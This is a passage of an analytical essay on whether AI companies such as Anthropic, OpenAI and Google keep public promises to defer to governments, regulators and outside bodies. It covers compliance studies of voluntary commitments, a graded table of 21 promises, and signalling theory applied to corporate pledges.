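On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the agency had made the request some weeks earlier and that any further work would be confined to a small team that coordinated with it. VandeHei writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work.

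Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) responded with a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and announced several restrictions:

- They had limited access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.
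- They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.
- They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

They did not announce a pause or mention that anyone had asked for one. They justified the research as a way to give defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

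The joint statement may not have been a refusal of the main request, though it reads like a polite one. VandeHei wrote the next day that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused, so one of them could have done so without announcing it. The White House shared the statement on X, which it probably would not have done if it felt defied. On 8 December, the NSA itself disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

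If the NSA did ask for secrecy and a halt, the companies gave it the secrecy but possibly not the halt. Secrecy was easier to accept because publishing an attack would have endangered the companies too. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on the same encryption as everyone else and do not expect to finish moving their systems to newer standards until the first half of 2027. A halt would have hurt them more, and they had a reasonable argument against it. However, the NSA probably knows more than they do about what China can already break and how likely China is to steal their work.

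### Deferring to officials or to the law

Officials argued against Anthropic that a supplier should not overrule an elected government, and the same argument supports Google's Pentagon terms. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more careful version of it for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders can't be certain what the system will do.

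Some of the facts support him. Amodei himself said that existing law might permit part of the surveillance he refused to assist, so Anthropic was applying a stricter standard than lawmakers had set. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. No commander would want to make that call during an operation. Few companies supply frontier AI, and if all of them insisted on the same limits, they would in effect be setting military policy.

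Anthropic was not the only supplier, and it never tried to stop the Pentagon from going elsewhere. Hegseth told the company at a meeting that he had plenty of alternatives, and OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within three days. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch suppliers, which is close to the freedom to decline business that Thayer allows. Hegseth exaggerated when he called this a "veto" over the armed forces. His ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic also did nothing to make military systems more predictable.

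The opposing view is that deferring to democracy means obeying laws that legislatures pass and courts can review, and that an official's demand does not have the same authority. No court has found that the law required Anthropic to sell Claude for either use. Hegseth could have tried to compel the company to do so under the Defense Production Act, and a judge could then have decided whether the Act went that far, but he excluded the company instead. Even the September ruling against Anthropic was about what the Pentagon may refuse to buy, and it did not require Anthropic to drop its limits.

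If that ruling stands, though, a company that says it defers to the law will have to accept the consequences. Anthropic told the court that the label put contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars at risk. In April the judges described this as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

The surveillance refusal also fits this view poorly. Amodei argued that the law was out of date, so he was acting before the legislature did, in the hope that it would eventually agree with him, rather than deferring to it. Anthropic was entitled to do that, since a business can usually decide what it will sell, but that is different from letting the public decide. Microsoft did much the same when it withheld facial recognition from the police, except that it promised to step back once there was a national law.

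Anthropic and OpenAI each cooperated with the government at some points in 2026 and opposed it at others. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon in public and in court, and then apparently accepted delays to its models, though no one has cited a legal basis for the delays. OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" terms in February, but in December it argued publicly against slowing research that the NSA reportedly wanted to pause. Both were more willing to cooperate when they already shared the officials' concern, as they did about cyberattacks.

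The two later episodes also show why it matters whether a request is public. The Pentagon made its demand openly, so judges could examine its reasons and voters could form an opinion of both sides. When a company quietly holds back a model at an official's request, it gives that official power, and the public may never find out. Officials have good reason to keep the details of a cryptographic weakness secret, because publishing them would help attackers, but that doesn't explain why they would need to hide which agency can delay a model, or under what law.

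I think the second view is the better standard for judging a company's promises, because under a law, everyone knows in advance what the company has to obey. But that standard works only if there is a law. If Congress gave a named agency the power to delay a model and companies the right to appeal to a court, a company that defied the agency's final decision would be in the wrong on either view.

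## How often companies keep written commitments

The nine cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often companies keep their promises. A fairer method is to check every company that signed a given document, as researchers have done for several written commitments. Most of these are ordinary safety promises, so the results are only indirect evidence about promises to defer.

### The White House commitments

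In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their models from theft and report publicly what they can and cannot do. They said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but they faced no penalty for ignoring them.

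Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own words. A company scored one on an indicator if it had published enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. The researchers used only the companies' own disclosures up to 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

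The commitment to secure model weights is a good example of how a score arises. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. This commitment has three indicators:

| Indicator | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity for the weights | 1. It described a secure research environment | 1. It described two-party controls and other measures |
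| A programme to detect threats from insiders | 0. No evidence | 1. Its safety framework indicated that it had one |
| Access only for staff who need it | 1. It described an access control protocol | 0. Its framework mentioned tools for managing access, but not specifically for weights |
| Score | 67% | 67% |

Anthropic may well have restricted access to its model weights in 2024, but it lost the point because it did not state this clearly enough in its published policy.

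All 30 indicators count equally toward a company's total. OpenAI satisfied 25 of them, for the top score of 83%. Seven indicators cover public reporting and three cover the security of model weights, so a company that publishes a lot can score well overall while disclosing little about its security.

The average score was 52%. Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%) came close to OpenAI, and Apple was last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did especially badly on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, IBM and Nvidia. (The conference paper gives slightly different averages in different places. The figures of 52% and 17% are the ones that best fit the individual scores it reports.)

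The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, the high scores partly reflect which companies signed first, and are weaker evidence of how a promise changes a company's behavior.

Some points were also very easy to earn. Labelling AI-made audio and images had the highest average of any commitment, 92%, but companies that made no such models got full marks automatically. The average among the eight that made them was 84%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Where a commitment's wording was vague, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against the goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because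 it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. A company with strong security may keep quiet about it, since too much detail might help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The 17% therefore probably underestimates how well companies protected their weights. A score could also be too high if a company described a programme against insider threats that barely operates, because the researchers had no way to check inside the company.

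The scores also can't separate what a company did because of its promise from what it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they changed.

Other reviewers have had to rely even more on companies' word. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed an accord that 27 AI and social media companies signed in February 2024, before that year's elections. According to the center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the reviewers rated the companies' own answers, accepting them as truthful without checking outside information. Such ratings measure how well a company reports on its promise, which gives an advantage to companies with good communications teams.

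### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

Promises to publish a document by a certain date are relatively easy to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared what the companies had published with what they had promised. Of the 16 companies, six (38%) had fully met the commitments by the deadline, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Counting partial compliance raises the success rate to 63%. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) lists Mistral, Meta and xAI among the companies that missed at least part of the promise.

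The list of signatories later grew to 20. By March 2025, 12 of them had published frameworks, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR didn't count IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, or Samsung, whose document covered AI that runs on its devices. In November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 had still not kept the promise, including all three Chinese signatories. In mid-2026 the French company Mistral and China's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no published framework, two years after they promised one. Companies seem to face few consequences for missing such a deadline, and most of those that hadn't published within weeks of the summit didn't publish at all.

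Publishing a framework was the easy part of the promise. The signatories also agreed to set limits on severe risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those limits. Nobody has a comparable count of how many companies have kept that commitment. Each company sets its own limits, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, found many commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether a company had kept them. There are also no standardised external audits of compliance, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

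The available evidence on the more demanding commitments is discouraging. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger limit, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026. All four had published frameworks, so a count based on published documents would record each company as a success.

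### Grades for safety practices

The index, published in July 2026, is the newest broad comparison of AI companies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. Five of the companies answered the institute's survey, and the rest of the evidence was mostly public. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

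Four of the companies also appear in the White House study:

| Company | Score on the White House commitments, end of 2024 | Grade in the AI Safety Index, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | C (for Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |

The two rankings are similar, but the index is much harsher because its reviewers judged whether a company's practices were good enough, whether or not the company had promised them. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so it broke no promise by not publishing a framework, but it still failed. A company can also satisfy most of a modest promise and fall well short of what the reviewers think the risks require. Readers can therefore use the index to compare how careful companies are, but not how likely they are to keep their promises.

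The Future of Life Institute, which published the grades, also organised the pause letter that Musk signed in 2023. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Independent reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator, so these two probably made little difference to the grades.

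### Why a list of broken promises has no rate

*Artificial Guarantees* is a more openly critical record by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It pairs statements by AI companies and their leaders with actions or later statements that seem to contradict them. One entry contrasts Anthropic's view that governments should create testing and auditing regimes with its lobbying against testing and auditing in California. Another contrasts OpenAI's support for regulation with its lobbying in the EU.

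A campaigners' list of broken promises is useful for finding cases to investigate, but it can't show how often companies break promises because it leaves out the ones they kept. If the list has 50 broken promises, the companies might have made 60 in total or 5,000. A company that makes more promises will also tend to have more entries, even if it is just as reliable as one that makes fewer.

The entries also mix different kinds of inconsistency. Altman once said that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us", and later said that artificial general intelligence would change the world less than people think. He may have changed his mind or his message, but neither remark was a promise. The short pairs also leave out context. For example, the entry on California omits Amodei's later, more favourable letter to the governor.

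### The Business Roundtable statement

A looser promise from outside the technology industry may be closer to the ones executives make about deferring to others. In 2019, 181 chief executives in the Business Roundtable, an association of leaders of large US companies, signed a statement that companies should serve all their stakeholders, including customers, employees, suppliers and communities, not only shareholders. Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, describe a sharp divide between people who saw a real change in American business and people who saw empty talk.

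In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) examined 136 US public companies whose chief executives had signed the Business Roundtable's stakeholder statement. They reasoned that companies that were really changing their purpose would have to revise documents that put shareholders first, so they reviewed bylaws, governance guidelines, directors' pay policies and the proxy statements sent to shareholders before a vote (Fortune, 2021). The companies had made few changes, according to Hinks (2021) in *Business Roundtable stakeholder statement ‘mostly for show’, says study*. Bebchuk and Tallarita had found earlier that very few of the chief executives involved their boards in the decision to sign.

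Some signatories may have had no need to revise their documents because they already treated workers and customers well to benefit shareholders in the long run, but then the statement committed them to nothing new. Companies can also change their conduct before they revise their documents, but Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared the signatories' claims with data and found no evidence that they had acted on the statement.

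### Do these rates apply to promises to defer?

The 52% figure is the average share of indicators for which a company published good evidence. It does not measure the probability that a company will keep any one promise, including a promise to defer.

Companies would probably keep binding promises to defer less often than they kept these written commitments. Most of the written commitments required some extra work, such as writing a framework or paying people who report flaws. A company that defers must let someone else make a decision, possibly one that stops it from selling a product. Ten of 16 companies failed to fully meet, on time, a commitment that mostly required writing a document, so it would be surprising if they did better when they had more to lose.

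Vague promises could get better scores because they are easier to satisfy on paper. If an executive says that society should decide how AI behaves, a lenient grader could give the company credit for almost any survey. For promises this loose, the Roundtable statement is a better guide than the White House commitments, because its signatories also accepted a duty to others in general terms, without naming an action, a deadline or anyone who could hold them to it.

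The Seoul record is most relevant to promises to defer by a set date. If OpenAI promised to let a public panel decide one question about ChatGPT by next June, the Seoul record would be a reason to doubt that the panel would meet on time, but it would not be evidence of whether OpenAI would obey a decision it disliked. To estimate that, researchers would need many decisions in which outsiders overruled a company. Of the bodies in the nine cases, only Meta's Oversight Board has made enough binding decisions for such a count, and nearly all of those concern individual posts.

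## Which promises held, and what new ones predict

The nine cases contain 21 promises to defer, which the table groups by grade. The cost column gives what keeping each promise has cost or would cost the company. "By law" means the company would have to obey the outside decision whatever it had promised.

| Promise | Recipient | Binding or advisory | Trigger | Cost to the firm | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
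| Microsoft: no facial recognition for US police (2020) | Lawmakers | By law | A national law | Some sales, probably few | Kept |
| Meta: Oversight Board (2018) | Experts | Binding on single posts, advisory on policy | An appeal or referral | $280 million committed by 2022, some unwelcome rulings | Kept in part |
| Amazon: pause on police use (2020) | Lawmakers | By law | One year, later open-ended | Some police customers | Kept in part |
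| IBM: exit from general-purpose facial recognition (2020) | A "national dialogue" | Not stated | None | Little revenue | Kept in part |
| DeepMind Health: independent reviewers (2016) | Experts | Advisory | None | Expenses and public criticism | Kept in part |
| Musk: step-down poll (2022) | Users | Binding | Close of the poll | A job title | Kept in part |
| Musk: AI regulation (2017 onwards) | Lawmakers | By law | A new law | Safety duties for xAI | Kept in part |
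| OpenAI: public sets bounds and defaults (2023) | The public | Advisory | None | $1 million in grants, plus staff | Kept in part |
| Anthropic: AI regulation (2023) | Lawmakers | By law | A new law | Few new duties so far | Kept in part |
| Anthropic: military decisions (2026) | The Pentagon | Binding, with two exceptions | None | Most of its limits on military use | Kept in part |
| Facebook: user votes (2009) | Users | Binding above 30% turnout | 7,000 comments, then the turnout | None, as no vote ever bound it | Dropped |
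| Facebook: internet regulation (2019) | Lawmakers | By law | A new law | Control over its speech rules | Dropped |
| DeepMind: ethics board (2014) | A board with secret members | Reportedly binding | Artificial general intelligence | Control of its core technology | Dropped |
| Musk: moderation council (2022) | Outside council | Not stated | The council's first meeting | A delay in restoring accounts | Dropped |
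| Musk: votes on major policies (2022) | Users | Not stated | Any major change | Control over policy | Dropped |
| OpenAI: licensing agency (2023) | Regulators | By law | A licensing law | Delayed or blocked releases | Dropped |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust (2023) | Trustees | Binding on board seats | Set stages of growth | None visible yet | Untested |
| Hassabis: standards body (2026) | Industry-funded body | Advisory, later binding | Proof that its tests work | Up to 30 days per release | Untested |
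| Altman: international forum (2026) | International body | Not settled | A deal between governments | Access to markets if it breaks the rules | Untested |
| Amodei: federal agency (2026) | Regulators | By law | A federal law | Blocked releases | Untested |
| Altman and Brockman: limits on superintelligence (2026) | Society | Not stated | A limit nobody has set | Slower development | Untested |

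Of the 16 promises that have been tested, companies kept one, partly kept nine and dropped six. Another five are untested. The table omits Anthropic's commitment to pause and Google's 2018 limits on weapons and surveillance because they were ordinary safety promises. It also omits Google's 2019 council because that was only an offer to consult. The companies dropped all three, so including them would make the record look worse.

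Promises to lawmakers and officials seem to have lasted best. Companies at least partly kept six of these eight promises, compared with four of the eight they made to users or experts. But three of those six concern facial recognition and date from the same week, and Congress never passed a law that would have tested them.

### Five explanations

An outside body should be harder to ignore if its members are public and it has its own money. Meta's Oversight Board and DeepMind Health's review panel both had published members, and both publicly criticised the companies they reviewed. The promises behind DeepMind's ethics board, whose members were secret, and Musk's council, which never had members, both failed. Independent funding may also have mattered, since a trust has kept the Oversight Board running, while the DeepMind Health panel closed when Google took over the business. Two cases fit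 this pattern badly. Microsoft kept its promise without any outside body, and Google's 2019 council had eight named members but lasted only nine days.

Narrow promises that outsiders could check did somewhat better than broad ones. Microsoft, for example, withheld one product from one kind of customer, and anyone can read the ban in its terms of service. Facebook's user votes fit this pattern poorly because they had precise rules. Musk's council does too, because he broke a clear promise about it within 22 days.

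Low commercial cost better explains which promises held. Microsoft had no US police customers to lose, and IBM probably gave up little revenue. No company in the table fully kept a promise that would have delayed or removed a major product. Musk's council doesn't fit this explanation either, because he could have appointed one cheaply and waited a few weeks. The Oversight Board is a partial exception in the other direction because it cost $280 million, though that is a small sum for Meta.

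Staff pressure seems to help produce promises more than it helps preserve them. Google wrote its weapons limits after a staff revolt and removed them seven years later, when employees had less influence. Microsoft is an exception, since its ban has lasted for years after the 2020 protests. Staff pressure can also end outside oversight, as it did with Google's 2019 council. Courts have played little part because few of these promises were enforceable contracts.

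Executives often argue that they could keep a promise if their rivals had to do the same. Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause fits this argument, but Microsoft held back from selling to the police while smaller suppliers continued to do so. OpenAI's licensing promise fits even worse, because a licensing law would have covered its American rivals too, and Altman still argued against prior approval in 2025.

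I think the best of these explanations is how much a company had to give up to keep its promise, and the next best is how narrow the promise was. The two are hard to separate, because keeping a narrow promise usually means giving up less.

### What a free promise can reveal

In game theory, cheap talk is a message that carries no reward or penalty in itself and that nobody can enforce. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much such a message can reveal. In the model, a sender knows something that the receiver does not, and the receiver makes a decision that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies, and the receiver can learn more when their interests are more similar.

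Suppose a company knows how risky its new model is, on a scale from 0 to 1 on which every value is equally likely. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the risk, and the company wants them 0.1 less strict. (For both, the harm from a mismatch grows with its square.) The company can then send at most two useful messages:

- It reports "low" if the risk is below 0.7. The regulator expects this and sets the strictness at 0.35, the middle of that range.
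- It reports "high" if the risk is above 0.7, and the regulator sets the strictness at 0.85.

A company with a risk of exactly 0.7 would like rules of 0.6. That is equally far from both outcomes, so the company has no preference between the two messages. If it wanted rules weaker by 0.25 or more, the regulator would learn nothing from its messages. The company could reveal the exact risk if its interests were identical to the regulator's, but its messages would carry no information if their interests were directly opposed, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains.

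An executive's promise to defer often tells the public little, because executives can make one without intending to keep it. It is more believable when the company wants what the public wants. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the same encryption as everyone else, so there was good reason to believe them when they promised to keep their attack methods secret. But a company's interests may conflict with the public's when a rule could delay a profitable model, so an executive's general support for regulation may show only that the company isn't openly hostile to it.

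### Signals that cost something

A company takes some risk in making a public promise if breaking it would damage the company's reputation. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or financial loss if it backs down. They describe four kinds, taken from Quek (2020). *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* classifies signals by when the sender incurs the loss and whether the loss depends on what the sender does next.

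| Kind | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It avoids the cost | Musk's public promise to obey the step-down poll |
| Sunk costs | At once | None. The money is gone | Meta's first $130 million for the Oversight Board, paid through an irrevocable trust |
| Instalment costs | Later, often in stages | None. It still has to pay | Microsoft's lost sales to US police |
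| Reducible costs | At once | It recovers some of the cost | Anthropic's permanent access for outside evaluators |

Microsoft's ban is an imperfect example because the company could avoid further costs by ending it. Quek notes that such instalments may need some other commitment to support them. Anthropic's evaluators are a looser match. The company gives up some secrecy now, and if Congress passes the law Anthropic wants, it will already have done work that its rivals haven't started. But whether it makes up for the lost secrecy depends on Congress as well as on Anthropic.

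Quek also ran experiments on whether people find such signals credible in international politics. For three of the four kinds, a signal with a small cost was no more convincing than one with no cost, and only a large cost made a difference. The exception was reducible costs, where even small ones helped. If the same is true of companies, IBM's withdrawal from a business that earned it little should not have been very convincing.

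A penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but be trivial compared with what a country could gain by breaking it later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls this the power shift problem and describes it as one difficulty the United States would face in reassuring other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. AI companies face a similar problem. Damage to its reputation might deter a company from breaking a promise over a minor product, but not over a model that its leaders expect to transform the economy.

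### A worked example

Invented numbers can help show how a promise that requires no sacrifice differs from an act that does. Suppose 30% of AI firms would accept an outside limit that required sacrifice and 70% would not. Of the willing firms, 90% promise to defer, but so do 80% of the unwilling ones, because promising sounds good and requires no sacrifice.

Among 1,000 firms, 270 willing and 560 unwilling firms make the promise. The chance that a firm is willing, given that it has promised, is

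0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 33%.

The promise raises the estimate by only about three percentage points. If 40% of willing firms take a costly step, such as supporting a strict bill that covers them, and only 10% of unwilling firms do, then 120 willing firms and 70 unwilling ones take it. The chance that a firm taking the step is willing then rises to 120 ÷ 190, or about 63%.

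A promise to defer is weak evidence that a firm is willing to defer, because willing firms make such promises only slightly more often than unwilling ones, at a ratio of 9 to 8. Taking a step that requires a sacrifice is stronger evidence, because willing firms do so four times as often as unwilling ones. A firm that has not taken such a step may still be willing, since 60% of willing firms don't take it either, but the probability that it is willing falls from 30% to about 22%.

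Repeating a promise adds little evidence that a firm will keep it, because the unwilling firms that made it once will mostly make it again. Endorsements are weak evidence for a similar reason. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman, Block's Jack Dorsey and Box's Aaron Levie among those who endorsed Hassabis's standards body within a week. Altman and Musk praised it too, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent", Axios reported. If nearly every leader in an industry supports a plan, their support doesn't help predict which companies would obey it.

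### When voluntary steps weaken support for laws

A promise can also affect whether lawmakers act at all. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They first asked people how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary programme by companies and asked again. The programmes varied in two ways:

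- **Depth:** companies would make their containers from 70% recycled material, or from only 30%.
- **Breadth:** all the companies in the industry would take part, or only half of them.

Even modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company joined. In simulations based on the experiments (Malhotra 2019), supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when there was no voluntary programme. A broad, demanding programme cut this to 4%, and a broad, undemanding one cut it to 16%. An industry could therefore get most of the political benefit from an undemanding programme, provided every company joined.

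These were answers to survey questions about the environment, and people may be harder to reassure about AI. A voluntary programme that works might also make a law unnecessary. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, in which all the leading labs would accept a review that cannot stop a release. Anthropic's six-week training delay is less likely to have this effect, because the company acted alone.

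*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper, reaches a compatible result. In its model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays, and firms regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts when no regulator is active.

### Were the promises sincere?

Some critics think executives never meant what they said. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports their view that OpenAI's April policy ideas were a cover for "regulatory nihilism". It also reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine California's SB 53 during the debate and of using its legal battle with Musk as a pretext to target critics. If Calvin is right, OpenAI deserves less credit for its restraint on SB 53. But insincerity is a poor explanation for Musk's support of SB 1047, which would probably have imposed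 duties on xAI, or for Microsoft's six-year ban.

In most of the cases, the executives may have made sincere promises and later changed their minds. Patell and Guest call a version of this the type shift problem, in which new people can take over decisions and the people already there can come to want different things.

The timing makes me doubt that this explains everything. Zuckerberg, Google and OpenAI all moved away from limits on their companies between January and May 2025, as a government hostile to regulation took office. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis published their proposals for regulators in June and July 2026, when Washington was starting to restrict models. Anthropic is a partial exception because it took a stand on preemption in 2025. Models had also become more dangerous by 2026, so the executives may have been responding to the evidence of that danger.

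Competition is a good explanation for Anthropic's decision on pausing and a weaker one for Google's decision on weapons. It can't explain why Facebook ended its user votes or why Musk never formed the council he promised, because neither promise gave rivals much advantage.

The remaining suspicion is that companies want rules that favour them over smaller rivals. A commentary in the Washington Examiner, written after Altman's 2023 testimony, points out that large firms ask for regulation all the time. Its examples include Philip Morris on tobacco, Uber on ride-sharing and a former H&R Block chief executive who wrote rules for tax preparers. Rules can favour large companies because compliance takes a smaller share of their revenue. A yearly audit that costs $10 million would take 0.05% of revenue at a company that brings in $20 billion, but 50% at a start-up that brings in $20 million.

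Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all proposed exemptions that would protect such a start-up. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* exempts any model below the frontier. But a well-funded newcomer would face the full requirements just as it caught up with the established labs, which under Hassabis's plan would help to design the first tests. The risk of regulatory capture is therefore real, but it does not explain why companies dropped promises, because a firm that wanted to use regulation against its rivals would keep asking for it.

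Executives' motives for breaking promises may not matter much for predicting what a company will do. Whether they were insincere, had been persuaded to change their minds or were worried about competitors, executives mostly dropped promises that had become expensive or inconvenient to keep.

### A small and selected sample

Sixteen graded promises are too few to distinguish between five explanations. Microsoft's ban was narrow, required little sacrifice and was easy to check, so we can't tell from it which of these mattered most. Seven of the 16 promises came from two men, Musk and Zuckerberg, and may reflect them more than the industry. The explanations also came after the cases, so a good fit is weaker evidence for them.

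About half of the 16 grades could reasonably be different. If Microsoft's promise counts as untested, no company in the sample fully kept a promise to defer. For the same reasons, the cases can't supply real figures to replace the invented ones in the worked example.

### Three regulators that don't exist yet

The proposals that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei made in the summer of 2026 are all specific enough to check.

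Hassabis's proposal has the nearest date, because he wanted the standards body to start work by the end of 2026. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, regardless of their country of origin or whether they are open. Its review would become compulsory once the testing had proved "effective and robust". Hassabis does not say who would decide that, so a company could keep the review voluntary for years by arguing that the tests were not ready. He wants the body to eventually develop its own secret tests, so that labs can't train their models to pass them.

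Altman wrote that his proposed international forum could be a "governance mechanism over the labs", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The article identifies enforcement as the main gap. Inspectors can examine an aircraft or a nuclear plant, but companies train frontier models inside data centres where outsiders can see very little. A month earlier, OpenAI had published its own plan for governing frontier AI, with an evaluator that could not block a release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), most of what that plan needs to work does not exist yet, and OpenAI leaves much of it for policymakers to build.

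Amodei's essay is the firmest of the three, but the framework Anthropic published with it is more tentative. In it, Anthropic lists the power to block models under "possible approaches" and accepts that policymakers could begin with something lighter. In one version, the agency could step in only after a specific failure, such as a missing evaluation, or after an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own view of the risk. Another version would require the agency to go to court first. These are sensible protections against abuse, but they also let Anthropic describe a fairly weak bill as consistent with its proposal.

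About a week after the essay, Anthropic was in a dispute with the government over its models. SiliconANGLE reports that a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced the company to pull Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted that the United States had no clear answer about who should make such a decision or what evidence should trigger it. Obeying the order therefore does not count as keeping Amodei's promise.

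| Proposal | Conduct that would keep the promise | Conduct that would drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Google submits its next frontier model before release and holds it back if reviewers find a serious danger. It supports a compulsory review once the tests work | Google releases a model over the reviewers' objections, or lobbies to keep the review voluntary |
| Altman's international forum | OpenAI supports a forum that can refuse to certify OpenAI, lets inspectors check its training runs and accepts an adverse finding | OpenAI praises the forum but lobbies against inspections or binding standards |
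| Amodei's federal agency | Anthropic publicly supports a bill with a power to block releases while the outcome is still open, and later obeys a block on its own model | Anthropic opposes the blocking power, or supports a weaker bill to defeat a stronger one that fits its proposal |

A company could appeal to a court without dropping its promise, as long as it kept the model off the market during the appeal. Anthropic's framework includes a fast route for such appeals.

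If governments create none of these bodies, the companies won't have broken their promises, but they can still show whether they are willing to defer. Google could give its next model to an independent tester 30 days before release and let the tester publish the results. OpenAI could revise its June plan so that the evaluator can stop a release. Anthropic could hold back a model that its outside evaluators consider too dangerous. It has also said it will give its legislative proposal "substantial financial backing", which outsiders can partly track. My guess is that all three companies will take part in voluntary reviews, which demand little of them, and that at least one will find serious faults in the first bill that would let an official stop a release.
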